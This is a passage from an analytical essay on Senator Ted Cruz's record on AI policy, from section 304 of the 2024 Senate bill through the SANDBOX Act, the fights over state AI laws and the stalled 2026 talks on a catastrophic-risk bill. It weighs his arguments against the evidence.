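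The amendment became section 304 of the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024). Within seven days of the bill becoming law, the president would have had to issue a directive stopping federal agencies from requiring, recommending, promoting or encouraging any of 13 "concepts or rules". The first nine concern race and sex in general, such as the idea that one race is inherently superior or that the United States is "fundamentally racist or sexist". They closely follow a list in Trump's 2020 order on diversity training, which Biden had revoked. The other four concern AI:

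- Designing AI "in an equitable way that prevents disparate impacts".
- Changing input data to prevent disparate impacts.
- Assessing disparate impact or equity before using a system.
- Having agencies review input data to make sure that it fits their view of "bias or misinformation" and does not contradict the government's position.

Press accounts differed on what the amendment would do. MeriTalk mentioned only the general statements about race and sex, which made the amendment sound mostly symbolic. IT Brew reported that it would stop generative AI from promoting certain ideas, but section 304 restricts federal agencies, not AI systems. Transformer's account was the most accurate of the three, quoting the provisions on equitable design and impact assessments.

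The item on input data fits Cruz's argument about speech well. An official who checks training data for contradictions of government policy is policing opinion, and a ban on that is easy to defend. The other three AI items go much further, because they cover hiring, lending and public benefits as well as chatbots. An employer could still have chosen to assess its screening tool, but the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law could not have advised it to. Yet the employer might lose a lawsuit over a disparate impact it had failed to notice. Cruz had said in 2023 that agencies should enforce the Civil Rights Act "as written", and the Act's text has included disparate impact since 1991.

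The wording was also broad, covering disparate impacts on any "protected class", which in federal law includes religion and disability as well as race and sex. Under it, an agency could not have recommended checking whether a benefits hotline understood callers with speech impairments, or whether a hiring tool rejected applicants from religious colleges.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor who had helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said the amendment "guts the AI EO", the White House budget office's guidance and any future federal action on AI, according to IT Brew. That was an exaggeration, because the reporting requirement and the work on cybersecurity had nothing to do with disparate impact. But he had a point about the budget office's guidance, because Section 304 would have banned any guidance that "includes" a forbidden policy.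 One paragraph on disparate impact might have invalidated a whole document until officials rewrote it. Chau considered this breadth a strength and recommended the amendment as a model for removing equity standards from federal AI policy.

The Democrats had a majority and could probably have defeated the amendment. According to a committee spokesperson's statement to FedScoop, quoted by IT Brew, Cantwell accepted it to avoid giving Cruz "a platform to amplify divisive rhetoric", and because there would be "many opportunities to fix the legislation". But section 304 remained in the bill when she reported it to the Senate on 18 December 2024. The Lobby News' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) lists no vote by the full Senate, and the bill died when that Congress ended in January 2025.

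### The Future of Privacy Forum

Cruz returned to the subject in April 2025 as chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, when he wrote to the Future of Privacy Forum, a technology policy nonprofit, about federal grants it had received to help agencies "support the equitable use of AI". The committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* quotes the letter, in which he wrote that the Biden administration's real aim was a framework for "policing speech considered objectionable by left-wing arbiters".

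The letter's most solid evidence is that the Forum edited a press release. In February 2024 the Forum announced that it had won grants "to Advance White House Executive Order of Artificial Intelligence". After Trump revoked the order and told agencies to end equity-related grants, the Forum changed the release's title to refer to "Privacy Enhancing Technologies & AI" and removed the references to equity. The edits are fair evidence that the Forum wanted to hide its earlier position, perhaps to protect its funding.

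The evidence that the Forum misused the money is much weaker. Cruz's office stated as fact that the Forum had used federal grants to lobby states for "left-wing AI laws", including an early version of a Texas bill, but in the letter itself Cruz only wondered how far the grants had influenced the Forum's work with state legislators. UnHerd reported that the Forum ran a working group whose members introduced more than ten similar state bills, and that the Texas bill's author sat on its steering committee. It also reported that the Forum's chief executive denied drafting or supporting the bill. Those bills required businesses to avoid disparate impacts when they used AI. Complying might be expensive, but the requirement mostly concerns decisions about people, and Cruz did not explain how it would let the government police speech.

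### Trump's order on ideological bias

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (excerpted by George Mason University, 2025). It addressed much the same fear as Cruz's, that someone would build "ideological biases or social agendas" into AI models. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the order barred agencies from contracting with companies whose chatbots display partisan bias, and that its examples were diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), critical race theory and "transgenderism". *Trump's order to make chatbots anti-woke is unconstitutional, senator says* (Belanger, 2025) reported that a company also had to show that its model was "truth-seeking". In its AI Action Plan, published the same day, the White House told NIST to remove misinformation, DEI and climate change from its risk framework, almost exactly the risks Cruz had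 singled out a year earlier.

Trump's order shares the problem that Cruz saw in Biden's. Someone in the government has to decide what counts as bias, and his order's examples of bias all come from the left. Senator Markey made this objection in a letter to Google's parent company (Sen. Markey's office, 2025). He called the order "patently unconstitutional" and said the government should not use its purchases to pressure companies to adopt political viewpoints.

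Defenders answer that the government is only choosing what to buy for itself. Private customers can still use any chatbot they like, and the order urges restraint in regulating models on the private market. It also lets companies meet part of the neutrality rule by disclosing material such as the standing instructions they give a model. R Street Institute's *Trump’s Woke AI Efforts Should Focus on the Real Problem* accepts much of this and judges the order unlikely to change the market or conflict with the First Amendment. But it warns that letting the government define "ideological bias", even for contracts, could set a dangerous precedent.

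The defense is weaker if the purpose is to change models for everyone, and one official came close to saying that it was. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a Senate hearing in September 2025 that AI companies were very eager for federal business. "So I think we have a lot of leverage here", he said, to create an environment where models are accurate and seek the truth. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Budd, Commerce Committee Colleagues Highlight Need to Bolster U.S. leadership* includes the exchange. Companies usually sell the same underlying model to many customers, so a change made to win a federal contract can easily reach the public.

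Trump's neutrality rule for federal AI purchases influences what models say, though less forcefully than a law would. Biden's order also set conditions on the AI that agencies used, including checks for disparate impact where appropriate. Those checks mainly concerned decisions about people, whereas Trump's rule concerns what chatbots say. If Cruz's worry is about speech, Trump's order should trouble him more than Biden's.

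In his published questions to Kratsios at that hearing, Cruz asked about state AI laws and his own proposal to waive some federal rules for AI companies, while another Republican, Eric Schmitt of Missouri, raised political bias in AI models. The following month Cruz held a hearing on "jawboning", which the Senate Commerce Committee described as suppressing speech by "bullying and threatening private companies". A contract condition is milder than a threat, so Cruz could condemn jawboning and still support Trump's order. He would find it harder to do both while maintaining that voluntary NIST guidance amounts to speech policing.

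That October, Cruz also wrote a letter about left-wing bias on Wikipedia, a common source of training data, and its effect on AI systems (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025). Two years earlier, he had told the FTC that examining training data for "bias" would mean policing protected speech. A senator's letter cannot compel a publisher to change anything, whereas the FTC's demand to OpenAI was compulsory. But Cruz had also objected to voluntary guidance, and a Senate committee chairman can apply considerable pressure with a letter.

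## The revocation and Cruz's light-touch agenda

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, as Cruz had predicted the previous July. Developers no longer had to send the government their safety test results, and Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported that the change took effect immediately.

By the time Trump revoked the order, agencies had finished many of the reports and recommendations Biden wanted. A policy director at the Business Software Alliance told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that these would probably stand until agencies replaced them. *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (Shepardson, 2025) reported that Trump also left in place a separate order on AI data centers that Biden had signed the week before. *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive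 Order* (Frazier, 2025) stated that the revocation reversed Biden's creation of infrastructure for testing advanced models. But the AI Safety Institute survived, and the Trump administration later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed an order calling for AI free from ideological bias (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025, *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies*). The order required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Within a month, Kraus writes, the Labor Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had taken AI guidance off their websites.

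### Cruz's response

On 8 May 2025 Cruz attacked the revoked order at a Commerce Committee hearing whose witnesses included Sam Altman of OpenAI. He said the order's audits and risk assessments had "inspired similar efforts in state legislatures", according to IAPP. He called guidance documents "something out of Orwell" and said "standards" was a code word for regulation. In an interview with the Daily Caller News Foundation on 28 June, he credited Trump with revoking an order that "would have crippled AI in America".

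The order was in force for almost 15 months without visibly slowing American developers. This is weak evidence against Cruz's position, because few models were large enough to fall under the reporting requirement and some of the planned rules never took effect.

On both occasions Cruz called Biden's order the longest executive order in American history. At 36 pages in the Federal Register, it was very long for an executive order, but his claim can be true only if manuals issued as part of executive orders don't count. Ronald Reagan issued the Manual for Courts-Martial, the rules for military trials, that way in 1984, and it runs to hundreds of pages.

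### The internet comparison

Cruz wants the government to treat AI as he says it treated the internet in the 1990s. He made this case at two summits in September 2025, in remarks published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*. He said President Clinton chose a light touch for the internet while Europe chose a "heavy-handed prior approval regulatory approach", and that AI presents a "similar fork in the road". He again cited the gap that has opened between the American and European economies since 1993, which he now put at more than 50 percent.

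He is mostly right about the United States. Clinton's policy framework for online commerce said that the private sector should lead. Congress temporarily banned new state taxes on internet access and passed Section 230, which protects online platforms from liability for most of what their users post. Besides the Microsoft case and the children's privacy rules, Kraus lists new copyright rules as an exception.

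The claim about Europe is much weaker. The European Union's Electronic Commerce Directive of 2000 barred member states from requiring prior authorization for online services and gave companies some protection from liability for what users posted. Kraus accepts that a 2002 privacy directive may have reduced investment in online advertising, but he also lists other possible causes of Europe's weakness in technology, such as taxes, visas and investment rules.

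The gap between the economies is poor evidence too. Cruz himself gave two reasons for it, technology and the boom in shale oil and gas, and the second owes nothing to internet policy. Population explains another part. Since 1993 the American population has grown by about 31 percent and that of the EU's present members by about 7 percent:

1.31 ÷ 1.07 ≈ 1.22

If output per person had grown equally fast on both sides, the American economy would still be about 22 percent larger.

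Even an accurate history of the internet would support a light touch for AI only if the risks were similar. A government can let people build websites and deal with fraud afterwards, but acting afterwards would be too late if a model helped someone make a biological weapon. The comparison works better for ordinary uses of AI, such as the stroke diagnosis tools Cruz has praised, where delay also harms people. Kraus adds that light regulation of the internet may have worked less well once social media arrived. In a 2024 survey of American teenagers who used social media, 56 percent said it hurt their sleep and 5 percent said it helped.

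Cruz's other main argument is that China will dominate AI if regulation slows American companies. Kraus agrees that leading in AI could benefit American security, but says some new rules might help. Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, has proposed requiring location tracking in advanced AI chips, which would make them harder to smuggle to China.

### The pause on state AI laws

Cruz first tried to put his agenda into law by limiting state regulation of AI. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate was considering the bill under reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes provisions that do not directly concern the budget. Cruz therefore turned the ban into a funding condition, under which a state could share in $500 million for AI infrastructure only if it paused its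 AI laws (The Texas Tribune, 2025).

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* described the program as optional and said it would not affect laws that apply to all technologies, such as those on privacy or child sexual abuse material. Opponents thought the wording put far more than the program's $500 million at risk. Public Citizen's *Bipartisan Opposition to Cruz's AI Moratorium Gains Momentum* claimed that a state could lose its share of the entire $42.5 billion federal broadband program, despite what it called Cruz's "hollow assurances". Divided equally among 50 states, $500 million is $10 million each, which a state might give up to keep its AI laws, while $42.5 billion is $850 million each.

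Supporters argued that startups could not afford to comply with many conflicting state laws. Cruz also objected to the content of those laws, complaining that Colorado's "turns AI into the left's DEI police". But his own state, Texas, had just passed a broad AI law, which Governor Greg Abbott signed that June. It carries civil penalties of up to $200,000, according to Biometric Update.

Critics mainly objected that Cruz offered no federal rules to replace the state ones. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, argued that states had to protect people because Congress had "proven incapable" of doing so. She worried about Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice. Cruz said the bill "explicitly and unambiguously excluded" that law, but Tennessee's attorney general still thought it was at risk.

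On 29 June Cruz and Blackburn agreed to a five-year pause with exceptions for laws on child safety and on people's names and likenesses. The exceptions covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems (Axios, 2025). Critics called this a loophole. A law against voice cloning is meant to burden AI systems that clone voices, so a company could have challenged it on that ground. Blackburn withdrew the next day and joined Democrats in proposing to remove the pause.

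The Senate removed the pause on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it, according to Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025), so Cruz must have voted to remove it. The result overstates the opposition. At least four Republicans had publicly opposed the pause, just enough to defeat it with the 47 Democrats and allied independents. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it, according to PBS.

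### The five-part framework and the SANDBOX Act

On 10 September 2025 Cruz released a five-part framework for AI legislation. Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* lists its aims: to promote innovation, protect free speech, prevent a patchwork of AI rules, stop harmful uses of AI against Americans, and "defend human value and dignity". The third part again sought to override state laws, and the fourth included measures against impersonation scams.

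Cruz's model for a law against a harmful use of AI is the Take It Down Act, which he wrote with Amy Klobuchar and which Trump signed on 19 May 2025. It requires online platforms to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. It does not require companies to assess their models in advance. This approach suits harms that a platform can at least partly reverse after a complaint.

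Cruz released the first bill under the framework, the SANDBOX Act, on the same day. A regulatory sandbox lets companies try something new while the government suspends certain rules. Kraus and The American Prospect's *Ted Cruz Attempts to Exempt Big Tech From the Law* (2025) describe the procedure in detail:

1. A company asks the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or change a federal regulation affecting its AI product. The office's director can also apply.
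2. The agency responsible for the regulation has 90 days to decide, with a possible 30-day extension. If it does not answer, the bill treats that as approval.
3. An agency that refuses has to explain the likely harm, and the company can amend its application. If the agency refuses again, the company can appeal to the White House office, which has the final decision.
4. A waiver lasts up to two years, and the office can renew it four times, for a total of ten years.
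5. Each year the office recommends regulations for Congress to repeal or amend. Congress can do so by simple majority, without a Senate filibuster.

Applicants would have to list foreseeable risks and explain why the benefits outweighed them. They would also have to report harmful incidents, and consumers could still sue for damages.

Kraus explains that the program could waive regulations but not statutes, so The American Prospect went too far in suggesting that a company could use a waiver to escape the Clean Air Act or the ban on employment discrimination. For example, a bank that uses an AI model it cannot fully explain to decide who gets a loan might ask to waive the regulation on explaining refusals to applicants, which the Chamber of Commerce wants to relax. But the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself entitles applicants to the reasons, so the bank would still have to give them. In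 other areas, though, a statute leaves nearly all the detail to regulations, so a waiver could remove most of the protection in practice.

R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act* makes the best case for the bill. Agencies rarely revisit old rules, and a 2017 Deloitte survey found that 68 percent of federal regulations had never changed. A rule that assumes every vehicle has a human driver may not fit a self-driving car. A two-year exception would produce evidence about whether anyone still needs the rule. Kraus accepts the problem but thinks self-driving cars need new standards rather than none, and the bill does nothing to favor writing new standards over having none.

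Automatic approval is the hardest part to defend. An understaffed agency could approve a dangerous waiver by missing a deadline, and a company with many lawyers could file more applications than the agency could read. Cruz had warned in 2024 that well-connected companies would shape AI regulation for their own benefit. His bill gives the final decision to a White House office that the same companies could lobby. Other companies could, however, use a simplified application to request a waiver the office had already granted. NetChoice, which represents Google and Meta, praised the bill.

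### Trump's order against state AI laws

Republican leaders tried again to pause state AI laws through the annual defense bill in December 2025, but the House passed the bill without the pause. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. Roll Call's *With executive order, Trump moves to undo state AI laws* reported that the order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court and directed officials to withhold some broadband grants from states whose AI laws the administration disliked. Cruz had supported the plan on X two days earlier, saying that opponents "would cede ground to China", and he attended the signing.

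His support is hard to reconcile with his letter to Raimondo, in which he attacked requirements that "Congress never expressly enacted into law". Congress had twice declined to pause state AI laws, and Trump was using grants and lawsuits for the same purpose. The order leaves an important check in place, because a state law stays in force unless a court strikes it down, but withholding grants does not require a court's approval first. The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI, so Cruz was supporting an order that might itself lead to compulsory reports.

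### The talks with Thune and Klobuchar

The December order called for a legislative proposal to Congress, and the White House published a framework in March 2026. The framework exposed divisions among Republicans, according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026). By September, Cruz was negotiating a bill on catastrophic AI risk with Klobuchar and John Thune, now the Senate majority leader. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that they might introduce it the following week.

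Most of what the public knows about the bill comes from unnamed sources. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) cites a Senate aide and a lobbyist who said the negotiators were considering a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was meeting this duty and send government auditors to test products. The negotiators were also discussing a federal power to block unsafe models, which companies could challenge in court, and a ban on enforcing state laws about some of the same risks.

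Cruz did not publicly endorse these terms, and his office did not immediately respond to Rozen's questions. He said publicly that he was working on a catastrophic-risk bill, that he shared concerns about AI safety, and that federal standards for advanced AI had to address state laws.

| | Biden's order, section 4.2(a) | Senate draft, as unnamed sources described it | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
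| Authority | Defense Production Act | New law | New law |
| Developer's main duty | Report training, security and test results | Show reasonable precautions | Have a safety plan and report incidents |
| Government testing | None required | By federal auditors | Access at least 45 days before release |
| Power to block a model | None | Under discussion, with a role for courts | None reported |
| State AI laws | Unaffected | Some overridden | Not addressed, in Cruz's view |

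If the sources were right, Cruz was negotiating over much stronger powers than those in the order he had tried to repeal. That is consistent with his argument about authority, because Congress itself would be granting the powers, but much less consistent with his policy arguments. In 2024 he had dismissed existential dangers from AI as "all theoretical", and sixteen months before these talks he had objected even to best practices.

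Other people's demands also complicated the talks. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, raised concerns publicly, as Gold reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026). Trump suggested on 14 September that existing law was enough. By 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar agreed that the talks were at a standstill. "I'm frustrated by that," Cruz told Everett and Gold in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). He added that the committee could consider a bill only in the session after the November election. Newsquawk, a financial news service, relayed a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic had put the bill on hold, but that report also relied on unnamed sources.

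### His objection to Warner's bill

Later on 29 September, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. Cruz objected, and a single objection defeats such a request. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards. Developers of the most advanced models would have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

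Cruz said the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted the bill to deal with state laws, and he warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner". The complaint about haste was reasonable, since Warner was asking the Senate to pass, without a recorded vote, a bill that did not yet have a number. But Cruz's negotiations were also private, and as chairman he could have given Warner's bill a public hearing.

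His point about judges is more substantial. A court could stop officials from punishing a company they disliked, though it might act too slowly to prevent harm from a dangerous model. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who cosponsored the bill, asked whether anyone should trust companies to regulate themselves just before enormous stock market listings. Cruz did not address that question in his reported reasons. On the same day, Trump and AI executives signed a statement that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

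Warner said on 1 October that he would keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). On 30 September, the day after he objected to Warner's bill, Cruz had also blocked a bill from Blackburn that would have let people sue over AI deepfakes (Raw Story, 2026, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*). Her bill, like the Take It Down Act, targeted a specific harm, so a narrow purpose is evidently not enough to win his support.

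### The Trump administration's own controls

By then the Trump administration was already restricting model releases. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Semafor called the unexpected order "another wrench in the works" for AI legislation. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not allow them back until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

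Reports on the autumn talks mention neither an objection nor an endorsement from Cruz. His stated principles are strong grounds for opposing the controls. He opposed prior approval for AI in 2023, and Congress had not passed a new law to authorize the controls. Section 4.2(a) of Biden's order, by contrast, required no approval. Cruz's demand for independent judges would also limit the Commerce Department if it forced a company to withdraw a model, but he made that demand when objecting to Warner's bill.

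### The end of his chairmanship

Congress had not passed a law on catastrophic AI risk by early December 2026. Cruz has little time left to pass one as chairman, because Democrats take over the Senate majority in January 2027 and the majority party chairs every committee. Gold (2026) reports in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that AI companies were preparing for a Democratic Congress even before the election.

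Cantwell is the most likely successor, and Cruz would probably return to being ranking member. He would lose control of the committee's agenda. By Kraus's count, the committee had received about 37 percent of the Senate's AI bills in the current Congress. Cruz could still block requests for unanimous consent, as any senator can. Most bills also need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need some Republican support to pass an AI safety law, and Trump could veto it.
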